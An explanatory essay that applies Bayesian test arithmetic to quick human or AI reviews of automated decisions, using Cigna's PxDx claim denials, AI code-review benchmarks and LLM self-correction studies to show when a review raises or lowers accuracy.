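# The decision-theoretic value of a quick review of an automated decision

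## What does it mean to treat a review as a noisy test?

Many organisations let a computer system make routine decisions and have a reviewer look at each one before it takes effect. These automated decisions stand unless the reviewer changes them. The reviewer may be a person or a second AI model, and often has only seconds to approve the decision or object to it.

A quick review catches some wrong decisions, misses others and objects to some right ones. An imperfect medical test behaves the same way, and the mathematics doctors use to interpret test results applies almost unchanged. We can use it to calculate how much an objection is worth, which we can't tell just from knowing that a human checks every decision.

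### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were signing off automated claim denials in seconds. The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags the claim for denial if the pair is not on Cigna's list of accepted matches. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims go to Cigna's medical directors, who sign the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in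 total.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrong denials, however many there were, would never be discovered.

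Cigna (2023) replied that the press had misrepresented a process meant to speed up payments to doctors. On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that medical directors review the mismatches. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted that it has used the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The label matters little here, since the software flags a claim for denial and the doctor's sign-off is the only check before the denial takes effect.

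Accounts differ on what the doctors look at. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which summarises both sides' positions in the lawsuit, the plaintiffs allege "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information sent with the claim. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

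The courts have not settled the matter. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the proposed class action to proceed. Courthouse News reported that the judge let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward because Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. Two of the six named plaintiffs remain after the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another in August. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027.

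Even if the 1.2-second figure is right, it doesn't show how many of the proposed denials were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones the doctors stopped. A doctor who sees only billing codes may notice an obvious mismatch in the software's list, but could hardly have caught the error in van Terheyden's case, because the evidence was in the medical record. Judging the review requires three numbers, none of which are in the published figures.

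### Error rate, catch rate, false-alarm rate

A system decides a case, and a reviewer looks at the decision briefly. If the reviewer passes it, it takes effect. If the reviewer objects, the organisation can let the reviewer replace the decision (an override) or send the case to a fuller examination (a referral). In the medical comparison, the decision is the patient and an error by the machine is the disease.

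- The **error rate**, *p*, is the share of automated decisions that are wrong before review. Doctors call the equivalent figure the pretest probability of disease.
- The **catch rate**, *s*, is the share of wrong decisions to which the reviewer objects. In medicine this is the sensitivity of the test.
- The **false-alarm rate**, *f*, is the share of right decisions to which the reviewer objects. Its medical name is the false-positive rate.

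*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for physicians, works through the example of the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart test done during exercise. The test is positive in about 70% of patients with coronary artery disease and about 15% of those without it, so *s* is 0.70 and *f* is 0.15.

The catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because anyone can catch every error by objecting to everything. A reviewer who becomes stricter without becoming more skilled raises both rates. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical illustration in which an organisation loses its automated checker and has to rely on people who are out of practice. These people catch 21.5% of errors if they accept a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% if they accept a rate of 20%.

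The catch rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *f* depend on the cases as well as the reviewer, since a blatant error is easier to see than a subtle one. Medicine has long had this problem. The primer reprints a survey of 13 studies of CT scans for the spread of lung cancer, in which the catch rate ran from 29% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 54%. An organisation that relies on a catch rate from another organisation's cases may be badly wrong about its own rate.

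Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, traces the idea of treating a human monitor as a signal detector back at least to *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985). Sorkin and Woods modelled an automated alarm and its human operator as one detection system watching partly correlated noisy channels. They found that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best setting for the alarm and operator together.

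### What an objection is worth

In an invented example, a reviewer checks 10,000 automated decisions, 2% of which are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly flags 3% of the correct ones. Most managers would be glad to have such a reviewer.

| | Decision is wrong | Decision is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 120 (caught) | 294 (false alarms) | 414 |
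| Reviewer passes | 80 (missed) | 9,506 (passed correctly) | 9,586 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The reviewer judges 9,626 of the 10,000 decisions (96%) correctly. But only 120 of the reviewer's 414 objections (29%) are right, so when the reviewer objects, the machine is probably correct.

There are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so 3% of the right decisions outnumber 60% of the wrong ones.

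Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts this in a form that one can use without drawing up the table. It is easiest in odds. The odds of an error are the number of wrong decisions for each right one, here 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Among the decisions that draw an objection, the wrong ones number 10,000 × *p* × *s* and the right ones 10,000 × (1 − *p*) × *f*. Dividing the first by the second gives

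odds of error after an objection = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *s* / *f*

The first factor is the odds of an error before the review. The second, *s*/*f*, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an objection indicates an error. Here it is 0.60 / 0.03 = 20. An objection therefore raises the odds from 1:49 to 20:49, which means that 20 of every 69 decisions that draw an objection are wrong, or 29%, as in the table.

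A pass is also evidence, though weaker. Its likelihood ratio is (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*), or 0.40 / 0.97, which is about 0.41. A pass therefore lowers the probability of an error from 2% to 0.83%.

A positive result on the heart test has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.15, or about 4.7, so it is much weaker evidence than an objection from this reviewer. But the primer applies the test to a patient whose chance of disease is already 30%, and a positive result raises that to about two in three. The positive result is more likely to be right than the reviewer's objection because the disease is common.

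The value of a reviewer's objections therefore depends on how often the system errs. If it erred in 10% of cases, 69% of this reviewer's objections would be right. If the developers then reduced the error rate to 0.5%, only 9% would be right, even though the reviewer had not changed. People who learned to trust a colleague's objections to an old system's decisions may keep trusting them on a new system, where most of the objections are wrong.

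When errors are rare, the credibility of an objection depends mostly on how seldom the reviewer objects to good decisions. If the reviewer in the table caught all 200 errors but still raised 294 false alarms, 40% of the objections would be right. If the reviewer still caught only 60% of errors but had half the false-alarm rate, 1.5%, the share would be 45%.

### Expected loss

What to do about an objection depends on how much harm the mistakes would do, as well as on the 29% probability. The expected loss of an arrangement is the harm from each bad outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. An organisation that makes thousands of similar decisions and always picks the arrangement with the lowest expected loss will lose least in the long run, even though some individual cases go badly.

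Let a wrong decision that takes effect cost *L*, and let an objection to a right decision cost *K*. Assume for now that every caught error gets put right at no further expense, and ignore the reviewer's wages. Then, per decision,

expected loss without review = *p* × *L*

expected loss with review = *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

Suppose a wrong decision costs $100, and an objection leads to a second look that costs $10 when the decision was right. Without a review, the expected loss is $2.00 per decision. The reviewer from the table reduces it to $1.09, of which $0.80 comes from missed errors and $0.29 from false alarms. The review lowers the expected loss even though 71% of the objections are mistaken, because each mistaken objection costs only $10. If each objection overturned the decision outright, *K* would also be $100, and the expected loss would rise to $3.74, more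 than with no review.

The formula does not specify whose losses to count, and in the Cigna case that choice matters a great deal. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. According to a company presentation that ProPublica obtained, Cigna would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that patients might pay more out of pocket. A wrong denial costs a patient a few hundred dollars, but a calculation that counts only medical costs paid would treat it as a saving, and a reviewer who stopped it would seem to be wasting money.

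### What the model leaves out

The model so far assumes the same catch rate however long the review takes, but a doctor with two minutes and the patient's file will usually find more errors than a doctor with 1.2 seconds and a billing code. It also gives every error the same weight, so a refused vitamin D test counts as much as a refused cancer drug. The table would therefore look the same whether a reviewer with a 60% catch rate missed the minor errors or the most harmful ones.

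The formulas also leave out changes in people's behaviour, because the three rates are fixed. A reviewer who has passed a thousand good decisions in a row may look less hard at the next one. The system's developers may test it less carefully because they know somebody checks its output, in which case the review itself raises *p*.

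## When does a review raise accuracy and when does it lower it?

If every objection overturns the decision, the reviewer who checked 10,000 decisions in the earlier example lowers accuracy. The 120 correct objections fix errors, but the 294 false alarms create new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 374.

A **repair** is an override that corrects a wrong decision, and a **spoil** is one that replaces a right decision with a wrong one. The final number of right decisions is the original number plus the repairs minus the spoils (Bui and Mai, 2026, *Who Should Verify?*).

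An organisation learns very little from counting overrides about whether reviews raise accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that is right two thirds of the time and people who override a third of its recommendations. Accuracy rises to 100% if they override exactly the wrong recommendations, but falls to 33% if they override only right ones.

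### The break-even error rate

A reviewer who rightly objects still has to find the right answer. The **repair chance**, *r*, is the probability that an override of a wrong decision puts the right one in its place. With only two options, such as approve and deny, *r* is 1, because ruling out one leaves the other. If each case has one right answer, then

error rate after review = *p*(1 − *s* × *r*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

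The first term covers the errors that survive, either because the reviewer missed them or because the reviewer replaced them with other errors. The second term covers the spoils. Accuracy rises only if *p* × *s* × *r*, the rate of repairs, exceeds (1 − *p*) × *f*, the rate of spoils. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives

break-even error rate = *f* / (*s* × *r* + *f*)

For the reviewer in the example, who has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the break-even error rate is 0.03 / 0.63, or 4.8%. A system that errs in 2% of cases is below this threshold, so the review raises its error rate to 3.74%. If the system erred in 10% of cases, the same reviewer would correct 600 errors and introduce 270 in every 10,000 cases, lowering the error rate to 6.7%.

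In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for AI models that revise their own answers to questions about financial reports. They count the facts that a complete answer must state correctly. A generic instruction to check and revise recovered 8.1% of the missing facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones, so the break-even rate was 45%. Their own method, which leaves some drafts alone and limits what the model may edit, recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%, for a break-even rate of about 13%.

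A reviewer with a high catch rate can still have a high break-even rate. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 114 pairs of hardware modules, each with one correct and one faulty module. The models saw one module at a time and labeled it correct or buggy. Eleven of the 12 caught more than 96% of the faults, but their false-alarm rates differed widely. The last column below gives the break-even rates for five of them, calculated with *r* = 1.

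| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 37% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no faults. But if a team accepted every module by default, and 5% of its modules were faulty, acting on this model's verdicts would raise the share of wrong decisions from 5% to 12.5%. Its 93% accuracy on the benchmark doesn't reflect this, because half the modules there are faulty. The break-even rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 is based on only two false alarms in 114 correct modules, so the true rate could be several percentage points higher.

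### More than half of all overrides must be right

With two options and equal stakes, every override either repairs a wrong decision or spoils a right one. The review raises accuracy if more than half of overrides are right, and lowers it if fewer than half are. In the original example, 29% of overrides are right, so the review lowers accuracy. At an error rate of 10%, 69% are right, so it raises accuracy. An organisation can apply this rule without knowing *p*, *s* or *f*, as long as it can find out which overrides were right.

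*When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?* (2026) describes a review rule that lowered accuracy. A control policy chose between two candidates, and the rule then kept or switched the choice. Over 1,440 decisions, the rule made 234 switches, and 188 of them (80%) turned a right decision into a wrong one. Even if the other 46 switches all corrected errors, there were 142 fewer right decisions than there would have been without the rule.

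The gain from a review also depends on how far the share of corrections among its changes exceeds one half. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether language models can tell when errors in a simulation matter. On a second look, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, which raised its score by one point. Counting only the corrections would overstate the benefit of Terra's review.

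### Why a better machine needs a better reviewer

The condition for a gain in accuracy can also be written with the reviewer on one side and the machine on the other:

*s* × *r* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

With two options, the left side is the likelihood ratio of an objection, and the right side is the number of correct decisions for each incorrect one.

| Error rate before review | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false-alarm rate a reviewer with a 60% catch rate can have |
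|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

The reviewer in the example has a likelihood ratio of 20, which is high enough to raise accuracy only in the first row. To raise accuracy in the last row, a reviewer with the same catch rate would have to object to fewer than about one in 1,700 right decisions.

As a machine improves, it leaves fewer wrong decisions to repair and more right ones to spoil, so a review can start to lower accuracy even though the reviewer works exactly as before. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) shows this base-rate effect in language models that reconsider their own answers. On a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. At those rates, review raises accuracy only if more than 13.5% of the initial answers are wrong. Only 10.7% were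 wrong, so the model repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159. If 20% had been wrong, the same rates would have raised its accuracy by 2.6 points.

In practice, the rates may get worse as the machine improves. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, compared three older models on mathematical word problems. The best model, which got 94% of its answers right, corrected 17% of its errors when asked to check its work, while the two weaker models corrected 27% and 29%. Li suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to fix because they more often come from misunderstanding the problem than from slips in arithmetic. The best model made only 30 errors, so this is weak evidence. For human reviewers, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which inspectors disproportionately missed rare targets, which would lower *s* as errors became rarer.

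A review can still raise accuracy as the machine improves if the review's false-alarm rate falls fast enough. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that, pooled across models, a second pass raised accuracy on every benchmark it used. Gemini Pro, whose first answers were already strong, gained less than the weaker models on two of them.

### Decisions with many options

A reviewer may see at once that a benefit payment is wrong and still have no idea what the right amount is. Suppose a decision has *k* options and the reviewer, having ruled out the machine's choice, guesses among the rest. Then *r* is 1 / (*k* − 1). For the reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, this gives:

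| Number of options | Repair chance *r* | Break-even error rate | Share of objections that must be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 13% | 75% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 31% | 90% |

The last column is 1 / (1 + *r*). It rises because a justified objection now repairs the decision only some of the time, while an unjustified one still always replaces a right decision with a wrong one. With four options and an error rate of 10%, the reviewer who would have cut errors to 6.7% raises them to 10.7%. The half-of-overrides rule still applies if we exclude overrides that replace one wrong answer with another. More than half of the remaining overrides must be repairs for the review to raise accuracy.

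Real reviewers only sometimes do better than guessing. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), language models revised their answers to multiple-choice questions with guidance from an oracle, so the test didn't depend on their ability to spot errors. They corrected between 17% and 37% of their wrong answers, whereas random guessing would have corrected 33%.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied older models that debated one another or checked their own work. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong, which corresponds to a repair chance between 6% and 47%.

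Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured catching and repairing separately on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. One model solved each problem, a reviewer accepted or rejected the solution, and the first model revised its work after a rejection. When the model reviewed itself, it caught 85% of its errors but repaired only 9 of the 41 wrong answers it rejected (*r* = 22%). It also rejected 35% of its right answers. A reviewer from a different model family caught 56% of the errors and rejected 2% of the right answers. The first model then repaired 12 of the 27 wrong answers this reviewer rejected (*r* = 44%).

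The second reviewer raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. Self-review raised it to 58%, a gain small enough to be chance. The self-reviewer rejected 18 right answers, but the solver changed only three of them, all to wrong answers. If the solver had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have dropped to 43%.

Because *s* and *r* appear in the formula only as a product, improving either one by the same proportion has the same effect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows this in a simulation of reviews in the main US food-benefit programme. It starts with AI that flags 80% of detectable errors and staff who correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When staff review only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target if either figure falls to 60%, and 21 reach it if either rises to 100%. An agency that already has a good error detector may gain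 more from giving its staff the documents they need to work out the right payment than from improving the detector.

### When mistakes differ in cost

An organisation may reasonably accept more mistakes if they are cheaper ones. Let *A* be the loss that a repair averts, *B* the loss that a spoil causes, and *c* the cost of carrying out the review. Then

gain per decision = *p* × *s* × *r* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* − *c*

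This is the previous section's expected-loss calculation with the reviewer's time added, for the case in which every objection becomes an override. Zhang gives a similar formula, with a weight on spoils and a penalty for computing, but the experiments weight repairs and spoils equally.

An invented pharmacy uses software to clear prescriptions. The software wrongly clears 2% of them, and the reviewer again has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. An objection blocks the prescription. A dangerous prescription that goes through costs $2,000 on average, blocking a safe one costs $50 in delay and phone calls, and each review costs $1.50. Over 10,000 prescriptions, the 120 repairs save $240,000, the 294 spoils cost $14,700 and the reviews cost $15,000. The review saves the pharmacy a net $210,300, or about $21 per prescription, even though it lowers accuracy from 98% to 96.3%.

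The break-even error rate becomes (*f* × *B* + *c*) / (*s* × *r* × *A* + *f* × *B*), which in the pharmacy is 0.25% instead of 4.8%. Much less unequal stakes would still justify the review. Ignoring its cost, a missed error would need to do only 2.5 times as much harm as a spoil. Unequal stakes can also work against a review. The one that cuts errors from 10% to 6.7% would do net harm if each spoil did twice as much harm as a repair prevents and the reviewer's time were expensive. If each spoil did three times as much harm, the review would do net harm even if the reviewer worked for free.

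Doctors commonly reason about such cases with Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* describes how a doctor compares the expected values of treating and not treating to find the probability of disease at which the two are equal. Applied to a two-option decision, the model favours an override when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds *B* / (*A* + *B*). When the stakes are equal, this threshold is one half, which gives the half-of-overrides rule. In the pharmacy, 29% of the reviewer's objections are right, well above the threshold of 2.4%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example of a low threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable, whereas they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

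### Separate sums for approvals and denials

The harm of a wrong denial is *B* when the reviewer checks approvals, because overturning an approval produces a denial, and *A* when the reviewer checks denials. The two kinds of review therefore need separate values of *A* and *B*.

Suppose a benefits office reviews 8,000 automated approvals and 2,000 automated denials, and 200 of each are wrong. A wrong denial costs the applicant $1,000 and a wrong approval costs the office $200. The reviewer has the usual 60% catch rate and 3% false-alarm rate on both, and the reviewer's time is free.

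| | Approvals | Denials | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Spoils | 234 | 54 | 288 |
| Saved by repairs | $24,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 |
| Lost through spoils | $234,000 | $10,800 | $244,800 |
| Net gain | −$210,000 | +$109,200 | −$100,800 |

The office would do much better to review only denials than to abolish the review, which is what a manager who saw only the last column would do.

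The same applies wherever a system's errors differ widely in severity. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, contrasts a misread letter in a paragraph of text with a misread amount that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar proposes no universal set of weights but argues that each organisation should set its own before looking at any test results. Otherwise it could choose the weights that make its review look good.

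### Does a more accurate reviewer always help?

A reviewer who is more accurate than the machine will improve the result if they decide each case independently and the organisation always uses their answer, but then the machine contributes nothing. A quick reviewer starts from the machine's answer, often with less time and information than they would otherwise have, so being more accurate than the machine when working alone does not guarantee an improvement. Bui and Mai show that if the reviewer's answer always stands, the gain equals the machine's error rate minus the reviewer's error rate *after reading the machine's answer*.

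In their experiment, a reviewer that was more accurate than the drafter still lowered accuracy. One AI model drafted answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 786 right. Two other models each got 803 right when working alone. Each then reviewed the first model's drafts. One repaired 93 wrong answers and spoiled 66 right ones, finishing with 813 right. The other repaired 98 but spoiled 122, finishing with 762. The first model's error rate of 21.4% was above the first reviewer's break-even rate of about 16% but below the second's of about 25%.

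A stronger reviewer usually helps. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) paired open-weight models on mathematics, knowledge, code and reasoning. The stronger model's review significantly improved on the weaker model's answers in 42 of 48 pairings. But on questions that the weaker model got wrong and the stronger one could solve alone, the reviewed answer was right only 40% of the time. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B working alone would have scored another 6.4 points higher.

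Something similar can happen to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two leading answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

A less accurate reviewer can still be useful. A clerk who can't judge a medical claim may notice that the bill names another patient. If the clerk catches only 5% of the errors but almost never objects to a right decision, the break-even error rate is close to zero. In Zhang and Shrestha's reversed pairings, where the weaker model reviewed the stronger, eight reviews significantly raised accuracy and 22 lowered it. Among models of similar ability, the helpful reviewers were better than the harmful ones at leaving the other model's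 right answers alone. On questions that only the stronger model could solve, the helpful reviewers kept its answer 92% of the time and the harmful ones 72%. The helpful reviewers were no better at getting their own right answers into the final result.

For the same reviewer and machine, *s* and *f* can change with how the machine presents its work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They varied how much the accompanying text said about the checks behind each recommendation, but kept the recommendations and the evidence the same. The reviewers caught nearly all the errors regardless of the text, but the most susceptible reviewer's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the text grew more detailed. With a catch rate near 100%, that raises the break-even error rate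 from about 37% to 49%, almost the 50% of a reviewer who objects to everything. An organisation that makes its system's explanations more detailed should therefore measure its reviewers' false-alarm rate again.

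## When does a review add nothing?

The reviewer who corrected 120 decisions and made 294 correct ones wrong lowered accuracy only because every objection became an override. An organisation that knew 71% of the objections were mistaken could have kept the machine's decisions. The review would then have changed no decisions, but the organisation would still have paid the reviewer.

### Why free information can't hurt an ideal user

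The **value of information** is the expected gain from seeing a signal before acting, if the decision-maker uses the signal in the best way. A reviewer's verdict is a signal with two possible values, pass and object. Its value can't be negative, because the organisation can choose the best action for each verdict, and one of its options is to ignore the verdict and take the action that would have been best without the review.

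Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the quantity as

value of a signal = lowest expected loss without it − lowest expected loss with it

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the proof in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He also showed that the value is above zero when at least one possible result would make a different action better, and zero otherwise, however much the result changes anyone's beliefs.

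A review can add nothing even when its verdicts are good evidence, as with the reviewer who has a 60% catch rate and a 3% false-alarm rate. When 2% of decisions are wrong, the machine is probably right even after this reviewer objects, so with two options and equal stakes the organisation should keep the machine's decision whatever the reviewer thinks. In the pharmacy, a missed error does far more harm than spoiling a correct decision, so an objection does change the best action and the same verdicts are very valuable.

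In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as good as another for everybody, whatever they have at stake, exactly when one could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the results of the first. Suppose a careless clerk loses one in six of the reviewer's objections at random. The catch rate drops from 60% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from 3% to 2.5%. The clerk only adds noise to the review, so no organisation could do better with the clerk than without.

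Many pairs of reviewers can't be ranked this way. For example, a stricter reviewer might catch 80% of errors but object to 20% of right decisions. If 10% of decisions are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this reviewer adds nothing, while the usual one cuts the error rate to 6.7%. But if the pharmacy's software wrongly cleared 4% of prescriptions, the stricter reviewer would be worth about $8 more per prescription than the usual one.

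The proof depends on conditions that real reviews often fail to meet. The organisation has to know how reliable the verdicts are. If it thinks most objections are right when only 29% are, it will act on them and lose accuracy. It also has to be free to ignore objections. A policy that turns every objection into an override removes that freedom, and fear that an ignored objection will surface in a lawsuit may do the same.

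The information must also cost nothing. If a review has no informational value, paying someone to do it leaves the organisation worse off. The review must also not change what anyone else does, for example by making the system's developers less careful.

### The range of error rates in which a review helps

A review can be useless because the machine is either too good or too bad. For a decision with two options, an organisation can choose among three policies. The gains below are relative to keeping every machine decision. *A* is the gain from a repair, *B* is the loss from a spoil and *c* is the cost of the review.

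| Policy | Gain per decision |
|---|---|
| Keep the machine's decision | 0 |
| Review it and override on an objection | *p* × *s* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* − *c* |
| Always choose the other option | *p* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *B* |

The review beats keeping the machine's decision if *p* is above the break-even error rate, (*f* × *B* + *c*) / (*s* × *A* + *f* × *B*), which is the lower limit of the band in which a review helps. It beats always choosing the other option if *p* is below

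upper limit = ((1 − *f*) × *B* − *c*) / ((1 − *s*) × *A* + (1 − *f*) × *B*)

Pauker and Kassirer answered the medical version of this question in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should order a test only if the probability of disease lies between a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold. Below the first, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the second, treat without testing.

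With equal stakes and a free review, the usual reviewer can improve decisions only when the machine's error rate is between 4.8% and 71%. At the lower limit, the machine is equally likely to be right or wrong if the reviewer objects. At the upper limit, the chance is even if the reviewer approves. Outside this range, the verdict should make no difference, because the machine is more likely right even after an objection or more likely wrong even after an approval. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with keeping every machine decision. The last column shows the review's gain over the better of the two policies without a review.

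| Error rate | Review and override | Always choose the other option | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.7 | −96 | 0 |
| 10% | +3.3 | −80 | 3.3 |
| 50% | +28.5 | 0 | 28.5 |
| 60% | +34.8 | +20 | 14.8 |
| 80% | +47.4 | +60 | 0 |

In the last row, the review raises accuracy from 20% to 67.4%, but the organisation would reach 80% without a review by doing the opposite of whatever the machine decides.

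Few organisations would keep a system that errs in 80% of cases, but a system with a low overall error rate may still err that often on one kind of case, such as forms with a layout its developers never tested. An organisation that finds such a group should stop using the system for those cases instead of adding a reviewer. If the decision has many options, the organisation can't simply reverse the system's choice, so the upper limit depends on the cost of deciding those cases from scratch.

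Unequal stakes can bring the upper limit down to error rates that seem low. The pharmacy's review adds value only when the software's error rate is between 0.25% and 5.5%. If the rate rose from 2% to 6%, the pharmacy would do better to block every prescription the software clears, even though a manager might well think the reviewer had become more necessary. At 6%, the reviewer would miss too many dangerous prescriptions.

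As the cost *c* rises, the range of error rates at which the review is worth buying shrinks from both ends. If *c* exceeds (*s* − *f*) × *A* × *B* / (*A* + *B*), which is about $27.80 for the pharmacy, the review isn't worth buying at any error rate.

### Reviewers who always approve or object at random

The factor *s* − *f* in that last expression is zero for a reviewer who approves everything, because *s* and *f* are then both zero. The reviewer might be lazy, but a conscientious reviewer would also approve everything if the file gives no grounds for disagreeing or the employer doesn't allow overrides. A reviewer who objects to everything is equally uninformative.

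A reviewer with *s* equal to *f* is harder to spot, because they would look busy and independent-minded to a manager who counted objections. Suppose a reviewer objects to decisions with unusual amounts or untidy paperwork, neither of which is related to whether the machine is right. Out of 10,000 decisions, 10% of which are wrong, the reviewer sends back 2,000. Of these, 200 are wrong, the same 10% as before the review. Acting on the objections would correct 200 decisions and spoil 1,800.

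A reviewer who was more likely to object to a right decision than to a wrong one would still be informative, because the organisation could treat an objection as a sign that the machine was right.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer can be good at the job and still be useless for checking a particular machine, because the catch rate counts only the errors that this machine makes. Someone who reads the same file and applies the same rules as the machine will tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Two AI models trained on the same data may also make mistakes on the same cases.

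Suppose a machine and a reviewer each judge the same 1,000 yes/no cases and each gets 900 right. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. How much information one's answers add to the other's depends on how many errors they share.

| Errors in common | Disagreements | Machine wrong in these | Errors both make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 180 | 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
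| 100 (identical errors) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the bottom row, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time catches none of the machine's errors. The reviewer and the machine give the same answer in all 1,000 cases, including the 100 they get wrong, so the organisation learns nothing from the review.

Letting the reviewer overrule the machine doesn't reduce the number of errors here, even when their errors are independent. In the top row, it corrects 90 decisions and spoils 90, because when two equally accurate judges disagree on a yes/no question, each is equally likely to be right. But the 180 disagreements include 90 of the machine's 100 errors, so referring those cases to someone with better information could correct most of the errors. Two judges with identical errors never disagree, which leaves no cases to refer.

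Independent signals can be worth much more together than separately. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, so either signal alone may be worth nothing. Two independent flags raise the probability to 83%.

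If the AI system repeated the doctor's reasoning, a patient with two flags would still have only a 6.5% chance of being sick. A hospital that assumed the flags were independent and treated everyone with two flags would treat about 14 healthy people for each sick one. This mistake of counting the same evidence twice because it comes from two sources is called **correlation neglect**.

Correlation neglect, or treating related pieces of information as independent, breaks the condition that beliefs must be correct, so free and truthful information can do harm. Suppose someone estimates the value of a house by averaging four independent, equally reliable appraisals. If an AI system accurately repeats one of them and the person counts it as a fifth, the expected squared error of the average rises by 12%.

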